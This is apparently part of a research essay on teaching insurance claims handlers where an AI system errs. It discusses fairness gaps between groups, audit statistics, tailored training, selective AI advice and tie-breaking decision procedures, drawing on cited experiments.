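A low scorer could still object to the design. If a label on the screen would work as well as a lesson and take no effort, an insurer that chose the lesson would disadvantage some of its staff for no good reason. Similarly, *What works to reduce socioeconomic inequalities in hospitalisations and readmissions?*, a systematic review, notes that people in marginalised circumstances tend to benefit less from public health measures that demand a lot of initiative from them. A patient who gets nothing out of a leaflet has a stronger complaint if the clinic could easily have telephoned instead.

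Mistaken low self-confidence is a stronger ground for complaint, since it is a false belief and not a preference. Research by Katyal and colleagues on anxiety and depression suggests that it sometimes accompanies illness. It may also be easy to correct. If the insurer has a record of the underconfident novice's accuracy in the error region and never shows it to him, he has reason to feel badly treated. But his complaint can't rest only on how much accuracy he lost. In the worked example, overconfidence reduced the expert's accuracy far more than underconfidence reduced the novice's, yet few people would say the expert was treated unfairly.

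It is also unclear whether people low in need for cognition are disadvantaged at work. Buçinca and colleagues called high scorers the "already privileged group" because earlier studies had found that they seek out more information and make more use of advanced software features. Their own evidence comes from online workers paid \$2.50 for one task about meals. Of the 191 participants who reported their education, 177 had or were working towards a college degree or a doctorate, so the lower-scoring half can't have consisted mainly of people with little schooling. In the loan experiment by Cau and Spano, high and low scorers were about equally accurate. None of these studies measured pay, promotion or dismissal. If low scorers do as well as others in their careers, a lesson that helps high scorers more would create a gap but wouldn't add to an existing disadvantage.

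### What AI advice does to the gap before any lesson

Users who take a lesson on an AI's errors already work with an AI, which may have widened or narrowed the gap between them. Recent experiments on this effect studied AI assistance in general, and none taught people where the AI fails.

Cruces and colleagues asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to answer an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem. A randomly chosen half could use an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. People with more education scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than people with less education when neither group had the assistant, and 0.139 higher when both did. The assistant raised scores by 1.242 standard deviations among the less educated and 0.834 among the more educated, a difference significant at the 1% level.

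Much of this narrowing came from the assistant doing work for people. Of those who used it, 64% pasted its full text into their answer, and the rate was 10 percentage points higher among the less educated. This worked well here because the assistant's answers were mostly good. Among participants who asked for a lot of help, those who spent little time on the task scored about as well as those who spent longer. When everyone then answered questions about the same problem without the assistant, the quick ones scored much lower, by about 0.67 standard deviations. The researchers didn't assign people to be quick or slow, so the groups may have differed in other ways. On tasks the assistant gets wrong, people who paste its answer would copy its mistake.

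At Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, an AI assistant narrowed the gap between customer service agents partly by lowering the ratings of the best ones. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, randomly gave some agents an assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. They sorted agents into fifths by their earlier customer ratings. On a five-point scale, access to the assistant raised the ratings of the lowest fifth by 0.812 points and lowered those of the top fifth by 0.283, so about a quarter of the narrowing came from the decline at the top. The top agents did not seem to be copying bad advice, since they used the assistant least. The researchers suspect that it disrupted their routines, because top agents who used it spent longer away in other chats and replied more slowly.

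These figures may exaggerate the pattern. The effects on the five groups average about 0.16 points, but the published estimates imply an effect of only about 0.05 for all agents. The gap may simply reflect better agents contributing more days of data. But unusually high or low ratings tend to move back toward the average anyway, and the statistical model may have counted some of that movement as an effect of the assistant.

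Other studies found that AI widened gaps. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) reports that students with high and low grades gained about equally from a language model, but students who were better at interacting with it gained more. Cruces and colleagues cite two more studies. In one, by Otis and colleagues, Kenyan entrepreneurs received AI business advice, and the stronger ones gained while the weaker ones lost. In the other, which covered more than 160,000 software developers, the gains went mainly to experienced developers. The results may differ because pasting an answer takes little skill, while deciding which business advice to follow takes a lot. Using an error rule is more like deciding which advice to follow.

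The claims system shows how a lesson could reopen a gap that AI advice had closed. These are the scores from the earlier example:

| Handler's own accuracy | Working alone | Always following the AI | Using the error rule perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 80% | 87% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% | 82% |
| 30% | 30% | 80% | 80% |

The AI removes the 45-point gap between the best and worst handlers, and the lesson brings back seven points of it. That increase is an intervention-generated inequality, but the gap is still much smaller than it was before the AI. The lesson makes nobody less accurate, so an insurer that cancelled it to keep the gap at zero would be levelling down, leaving some handlers less accurate than they could be without helping anyone.

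Some ways of using AI raise both the average and the lowest scores. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, simulated a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. They used data from experiments where people had judged the same cases with and without AI advice. Advice helped weak, middling and strong performers. The tie-breaking procedure beat advice by 8 percentage points for weak performers, 3.2 for middling ones and 1.9 for strong ones.

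Weak performers did better partly because a more accurate person often broke the tie, so they did not become more skilled themselves. Across the researchers' datasets, the procedure needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. When the AI was wrong, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate than ordinary advice, because the tie-breaker often made the same mistake as the AI. It would therefore be a poor substitute for an error rule inside an error region.

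### What an audit has to report

Cruces and colleagues offer a good model for an audit, because they planned their experiment around the gap and registered the analysis in advance. Applied to the insurer, their statistical model is:

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × stronger group + β₂ × training + β₃ × stronger group × training

Without training, the weaker group's accuracy is β₀ and the gap between the groups is β₁. Training raises the weaker group's accuracy by β₂ and changes the gap by β₃. For all three trainings, β₀ is 50 and β₁ is 10.

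| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain of the weaker group (β₂) | 5 | 10 | 6 |
| Gain of the stronger group (β₂ + β₃) | 15 | 5 | −4 |
| Change in the gap (β₃) | 10 | −5 | −10 |

Judged by β₃ alone, C is the best training, although it makes the stronger group worse. An audit therefore has to report each group's gain as well as the interaction test. It also needs each group's actual accuracy, because the gains don't show who started behind or whether anyone ended up accurate enough to do the job. For advice from an AI, this should include accuracy without the AI, with the AI and after the lesson.

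If individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the interaction test needs about 280 people for an 80% chance of detecting the widening under A and about 1,130 for the narrowing under B. Few experiments on AI advice are that large, so the audit should also report the range of effects compatible with the data. When Cruces and colleagues asked questions after removing the assistant, people with more education outscored those with less by 0.300 standard deviations among those who had never had the assistant and by 0.200 among those who had. The difference between these gaps was not significant (p = 0.398). By a rough calculation from that p-value, the data are compatible with anything from the assistant closing the whole gap to widening it by 0.13 standard deviations.

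An audit should also count people who never reached the lesson. Cruces and colleagues counted everyone who was offered the assistant and finished the experiment, whether or not they used it. But only 1,174 of the 1,795 eligible people finished, and the requirement to have a personal computer excluded less educated people slightly more often.

Finally, whether training seems fair can depend on which trait researchers use to compare users, as in the case of tobacco prices. A researcher who tests expertise, self-confidence, need for cognition and schooling, but publishes only the trait with a significant result, could make almost any training look unfair or leave out the one group it harmed. Lorenc and colleagues ask researchers to report every planned comparison between groups, significant or not.

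## Should training and AI advice be tailored to the person?

An insurer could give staff different lessons if they respond differently to the same one, but this is worthwhile only if the best lesson for one group is worse for another. In the worked example, teaching the error rule raised a moderately overconfident handler's score by 12 points and did not change an extremely overconfident handler's score. The lesson harmed neither, so the insurer could teach it to everyone.

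### An AI that withholds some of its advice

The best evidence that one design can help some users and hurt others comes from the abstention experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues. They recruited 400 people from the general online population, plus 100 who held active trading accounts and 100 who took little part in their household's financial decisions. After exclusions, 455 remained.

Everyone made eight financial decisions. One group received AI advice on all eight, while the other saw "No advice available" on two of the middle four, chosen at random. On the last two decisions, the AI in both groups recommended a sound option that differed from the person's first choice, and the researchers counted how often people switched to it. They preregistered their analysis after a pilot with 113 people gave results in the same direction.

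| Last two decisions | AI always advised | AI sometimes withheld advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts (115) who switched to the AI's option | 38.2% | 53.3% | +15.1 points |
| Everyone else (340) who switched to the AI's option | 73.4% | 68.1% | −5.3 points |
| Self-rated experts' final answers that were right | 78% | 87% | +9 points |
| Everyone else's final answers that were right | 90% | 85% | −5 points |

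The interaction for switching was significant, but the change within each group is less certain. The fall among the non-experts was about 1.3 times its standard error, which is not significant. A rough calculation from the same analysis puts the rise among self-rated experts at about 1.8 times its standard error (p = 0.07). The evidence that the two groups respond differently to withheld advice is therefore stronger than the evidence that withholding it helps one group or hurts the other.

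The result also depends on where the researchers set the cutoff between the groups. When they lowered it so that nearly half the sample counted as experts, the interaction shrank to about a quarter of its size and was no longer significant. When they counted only the 30 most confident people as experts, the interaction doubled. Tested skill made no detectable difference, although the researchers could measure it only from the first two or first six answers.

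Wolczynski and colleagues think that people who trust their own judgement find it tiring to judge each piece of advice, and that withholding some advice gives them a rest. When self-rated experts had started with a wrong answer, those whose AI always gave advice took it 56.7% of the time early on and 41.4% later. Among those whose AI withheld some advice, the rate rose from 60.6% to 67.2%. The experts also rated the advice as less of a burden when the AI withheld some of it (2.14 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), while the other participants gave the same rating either way.

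The researchers say this relief accounts for the difference between the groups, but they estimate that it raised experts' acceptance by only 2.3 percentage points, out of a rise of about 15. The rest seems to disappear because their statistical model uses a single remaining effect for both groups, so the experts' rise and the others' fall largely cancel out. Participants also rated the burden only after making their decisions.

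The AI's advice was always sound, so accepting it never hurt anyone. On the four middle decisions, people with the selective AI, which withheld some advice, ended up right 83% of the time, compared with 91% for the others. The published averages imply that, over the last six decisions, self-rated experts gained about one percentage point of accuracy from the selective AI and everyone else lost nearly eight. The researchers had told participants that the selective AI would advise only when its advice was highly valuable, but it actually withheld advice at random.

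A real system would withhold advice where it is weak. The insurer's system could build in the error rule by showing no recommendation for water damage in rented flats. Handlers who are right at least half the time on their own, and who follow the system on other claims, would then score as well as if they applied the rule perfectly, without having to remember it. The weak novice would do slightly worse, so he is the only person in the example who needs a different version. The extremely overconfident expert would be unaffected, unless having less advice to judge made her more willing to follow the rest.

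### What would tailoring have been worth?

If everyone in the experiment had used the selective AI, average acceptance would have changed by (115 × 15.1 − 340 × 5.3)/455, or about −0.1 points. A manager who looked only at that average would conclude that the selective AI made no difference. If only the self-rated experts had used it, average acceptance would have risen by 115 × 15.1/455, or about 3.8 points. These calculations are not in the paper.

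The benefit of tailoring depends on how many users see themselves as experts. The table compares tailoring with giving everyone whichever single version works better, assuming the two effects stay the same.

| Share of self-rated experts | Selective AI for everyone | Selective AI for experts only | Gain over the better single version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −3.3 points | +1.5 points | 1.5 points |
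| 25% (this sample) | −0.1 points | +3.8 points | 3.8 points |
| 50% | +4.9 points | +7.6 points | 2.7 points |
| 80% | +11.0 points | +12.1 points | 1.1 points |

Tailoring helps most when about 26% of users are experts, almost exactly the share in this sample. The researchers recruited extra people at both ends of the scale, so other groups of users could easily have a different mix and benefit less.

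The 3.8-point gain is also uncertain, with a standard error of about 2. More importantly, it depends on the fall among the other users being real. If the selective AI does them no harm, the insurer could give it to everyone and skip the questionnaire. Higher acceptance is useful only where the advice is good, and giving the selective AI to experts alone would have raised average accuracy over the last six decisions by only about a quarter of a point.

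### The older case from education

Teachers have also long had to choose whether to tailor their methods to the person. In the 1970s, the educational psychologists Lee Cronbach and Richard Snow studied what they called aptitude-treatment interactions, in which the effect of a teaching method depends on a trait of the learner. Researchers who study AI advice would call such a trait a moderator.

The best-known example is the expertise reversal effect, which Slava Kalyuga has done much to establish. The encyclopedia article *Expertise reversal effect* explains that detailed guidance helps novices, but experts often do better with less of it. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, an article for teachers, suggests that motivation may explain this, since extra support makes a novice feel more competent but can make an expert feel less free.

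The article also describes a 2025 meta-analysis of this effect by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod, which combined 60 studies and almost 6,000 learners. The studies averaged about 100 learners each, too few for most of them to detect an interaction of typical size.

To apply the effect to error training, we need to know what the learner is an expert in. After twenty years of claims, Marta knows burst pipes, but she may know nothing about where the system fails. By this reasoning, she needs plenty of guidance on the system's failures and very little on judging leaks, so a course that reduced both because of her experience would serve her poorly.

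Education research also offers evidence on whether the software or the learner should do the tailoring. Chernikova, Sommerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Personalization through adaptivity or adaptability?*, analysed 217 studies in which higher-education students learned from simulations. It worked better for the computer to decide how much support students received, but students seemed to do better when they decided for themselves how to move through the tasks. This suggests that the insurer's software should decide when to show hints, and the handler should decide when to go on to harder claims.

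The benefits of tailored teaching may also take time to appear. Sibley and Fabian report that on a later test, students whose teaching was adapted with the help of technology did better than students taught as usual, but not on a test right after the lessons. A quiz at the end of error training could therefore miss the benefit of tailoring.

### AI systems that adapt their help

In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Buçinca, who led the meal study, and other colleagues describe a method for letting software choose the help each user gets. Before each decision, the program picks one of four options: no help, a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, or help on request. The choice depends partly on whether the person's need for cognition is high or low.

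The program uses offline reinforcement learning to find the sequences of help that earn the most reward over time. "Offline" means that it learns from records of past sessions instead of experimenting on current users. The researchers used two rewards, accuracy on the current decision and accuracy on later tasks without AI. These can conflict, because a ready answer may help someone now but teach them little. Since learning takes mental effort, the researchers expected people with high and low need for cognition to benefit from different kinds of help when the goal was learning.

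Neither reward measures whether people learn where the AI errs. A designer could add a reward that does, such as one based on how well users predict the AI's mistakes. But the program would then need records of people of each type receiving each kind of lesson, and nobody has collected them.

It is also unclear who should get more help. Ghosh and colleagues suggest, but did not test, giving structured prompts to people who rarely revise their first judgement and lighter prompts to people who already reflect a lot. In the meal study, people who enjoy thinking accepted the AI's plausible wrong suggestions far more often than others did, so lighter prompts could take help away from those who over-relied the most.

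The study closest to testing tailoring by self-confidence, an experiment by Cau and Spano, found little support for it. Ordinary advice after a first answer improved calibration, but help that varied with each person's calibration did not. The rule for sorting people may partly explain this, because it classed nearly everyone as overconfident. A course tailored by that rule would be nearly the same for everyone.

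### Tailored arguments

Software can also tailor what it says to persuade someone. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 American investors to rank three drug companies' shares, discuss them with a chatbot and rank them again. They used real market data without the companies' names and chose companies for which several rankings were defensible. They assigned the chatbot one of the six possible rankings to argue for in advance, regardless of what the participant thought.

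For half the participants, the chatbot tied its arguments to their age, work, income, household and values. Of these participants, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others. The tailoring also moved them closer to the chatbot's ranking. They noticed that the chatbot was influencing them more, but their ratings of how correct, trustworthy and intelligent it was were not detectably higher. Matching the chatbot's style to people's personalities had no reliable effect on their rankings.

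In Rahman and colleagues' study, participants with less investment experience said the chatbot influenced them more, and 52.0% of them changed their ranking, compared with 38.6% of the more experienced participants. But the researchers found no reliable evidence that personalisation affected the two groups differently. One of their twelve tests for such a difference gave p = 0.042, which rose to 0.500 after they corrected for the number of tests.

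This null result is weak evidence because the study was designed to detect the average effect of personalisation. It had an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.37 standard deviations. By a rough calculation from the group sizes, an interaction with experience would have had to be about 0.75 standard deviations to have the same chance of being detected.

The finding about persuasion matters more for error training. The tailored arguments moved people towards whichever ranking the researchers had assigned, so similar arguments from an AI could probably persuade people just as well to accept a wrong recommendation. If the insurer's system showed Owen an argument for why a suspicious leak should worry someone of his age and income, he might find it harder to apply what he had learned about water damage. It seems safer to tailor the teaching and the amount of advice than the system's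 arguments.

### A course for three people

No experiment has tested a tailored course on an AI's errors. The table outlines one for three kinds of handler and marks which parts have evidence. "Tested" means tested on AI advice in general, unless noted otherwise.

| Handler | Part of the course | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident expert | judges practice claims alone and learns when she was wrong and too sure | tested: reduced under-reliance, but not in a group of experts |
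| Overconfident expert | compares her score with the system's on ordinary claims | conjectured |
| Overconfident expert | sees no recommendation in the error region | conjectured: the tested version withheld sound advice at random from self-rated experts |
| Underconfident novice | compares his score in the error region with the system's | conjectured: a tutorial with similar feedback may have harmed people who underestimated themselves |
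| Underconfident novice | learns the error rule and how accurate the system is on other claims | conjectured for novices: error lessons helped on one task and not on another |
| Underconfident novice | gets advice on every claim at first | weak evidence: the fall in acceptance without it was not significant |
| Low-effort user | learns one short rule about one region | conjectured |
| Low-effort user | sees a label on claims in the region | tested: one warning design worked, but advice about software-guessed regions did not |
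| Low-effort user | enters an answer before seeing advice | tested by need for cognition: no clear difference in who gains |

The novice should get constant advice in the region only until his practice score there beats the system's 40%. After that, constant advice gives him more chances to defer when he shouldn't. If his score stays below 40%, he should keep the advice and spend his training time on judging claims.

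Real handlers won't all fit these three types. Cau and Spano cite studies in which people high in need for cognition were more prone to overconfidence, so a beginner who loves hard problems may need the expert's course. A handler who is overconfident and dislikes effort would need an easy way to find out that she is often wrong, such as a running score on the screen, but no one has tested that either.

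Much of this tailoring can be done without sorting people into groups. Every handler can take the same course and see their own scores on the same practice claims, so only the feedback is personal.

### Sorting people or watching what they do

Wolczynski and colleagues recommend a short self-rating questionnaire when people first start using a system, but it will put some people in the wrong group. If it misplaced one in five self-rated experts and one in five of the others, the gain from tailoring in the acceptance example would fall from 3.8 points to about 2.3. Some experts would miss out on the selective AI, and some of the others would lose advice they would have used. If it misplaced half of each group, the gain would disappear. Misplacing a weak novice in error training could be worse if the course encouraged him to trust himself.

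Staff can also give the answers that suit them. It is easy to agree with "I would prefer complex to simple problems" when an employer will read the form. A handler who finds the system annoying could call herself an expert to see less of it. Participants in the experiments had little reason to lie, so they may have answered more honestly than staff would at work.

Even accurate labels could do harm. If Owen learns that his course is for people who avoid effort, he may take it as an insult or start to believe it, and his manager may remember it when choosing whom to promote. A personality score collected for training could also end up in decisions about pay or dismissal. None of the experiments measured these effects. Rahman and colleagues' chatbot needed only a short profile of each person, so an employer's data could be very useful to a persuasive system.

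The alternative is to adapt to what people do. The insurer's software could record each handler's first answer, the system's advice and the final answer, then compare how often the handler switches to the advice inside and outside the error region. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses a similar measure, the share of disagreements in which a person switches to the AI's prediction. Someone who switches equally often in both isn't using the rule, whatever their questionnaire answers. The records also reflect changes as people gain skill, whereas a questionnaire from the first day goes out of date.

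The insurer would need time to collect enough data, however. Suppose Marta judges 20 claims a day, of which four are in the region. If she is right 75% of the time, the system is right 40% of the time and there are only two possible answers, they will disagree on about two of those four. Two working weeks would produce about 22 disagreements, so the estimate of how often she switches would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points. That is precise enough to identify a handler who always defers, but not much more.

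Behaviour is also ambiguous, because a weak novice and an underconfident one would have the same records, although only one of them is right to switch. Handlers who know that the software counts their overrides might also overrule the system in the region just to look alert.

Watching people can be more intrusive than asking them questions. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) describes a system that monitored mouse movements and the skin's electrical activity for signs of mental overload, and offered AI help when it detected them. Accuracy was 41% without help and 62% with help timed this way. When the researchers gave help at random or deliberately wrong times, accuracy was 51% and 55%, so timing accounted for 7 to 11 of the 21 points. Even if such a system worked for error rules, few claims handlers would want to wear skin sensors at work.

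The insurer could start by tailoring advice to the claim, because labelling claims for water damage in rented flats requires no information about the handler. Scores on practice claims are the next best guide, since they measure the skill that determines whether a handler should overrule the system. They are also harder to fake than a self-rating, although a handler could get claims wrong on purpose. A personality questionnaire adds the least, because no study has shown which lesson suits people with a given score.

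### Decisions without judging advice

Tailoring is less necessary in designs where nobody has to decide whether to trust the AI, such as the tie-breaking procedure of Berger and colleagues. Across ten datasets with over 41,000 human judgements, the procedure was on average 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice.

The gain came from how the two methods settle disagreements. When the AI was right and people disagreed with it, they took its advice 34% of the time, whereas the independent tie-breaker gave the AI's answer 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people with advice kept their own right answer 80% of the time, and the tie-breaker gave the right answer 47% of the time. The tie-breaker method did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

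A skilled team can make up for much of this weakness with wrong advice. If the first person is right with probability *p*, the AI with probability *a*, the tie-breaker also with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent, the chance of a right decision between two options is:

*pa* + *p*²(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*ap*

The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the person is right and the tie-breaker agrees with them, and where only the AI is right and the tie-breaker agrees with it. The next table applies the formula to "pay" or "investigate" decisions, for a system that is right on 90% of ordinary claims and 40% of claims in the region.

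| Accuracy of both handlers | Ordinary claims | Claims in the region | All claims | Always following the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 71% | 86% | 80% |
| 50% | 70% | 45% | 65% | 80% |

Two skilled handlers who didn't know the region exists would score 86%, only a point less than one of them would score by using the error rule perfectly. Within the region, they would score 71%, while one skilled handler working alone would score 75%, so the insurer should still leave the system out of those decisions if it knows where the region is. The insurer would also need the second handler on 35% of claims, which could cost more than a lesson.

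The procedure spares people from judging the advice but still relies on their judgement of the case, so for handlers who are right half the time, it is much worse than following the system. Berger and colleagues found the same weakness in real data. Their method did worse than AI advice with explanations in three comparisons, all involving fake hotel reviews, which people working alone spotted only 51% of the time.

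The procedure works best when the tie-breaker is good at the task. Weak performers were 17 points more accurate with a strong tie-breaker than with AI advice, but about a point less accurate with a weak tie-breaker than with AI advice. Berger and colleagues suggest giving the role to senior staff, because only a minority of cases need a tie-breaker. This is also a form of tailoring, but it is based on how well people judge cases, which an employer can test directly.
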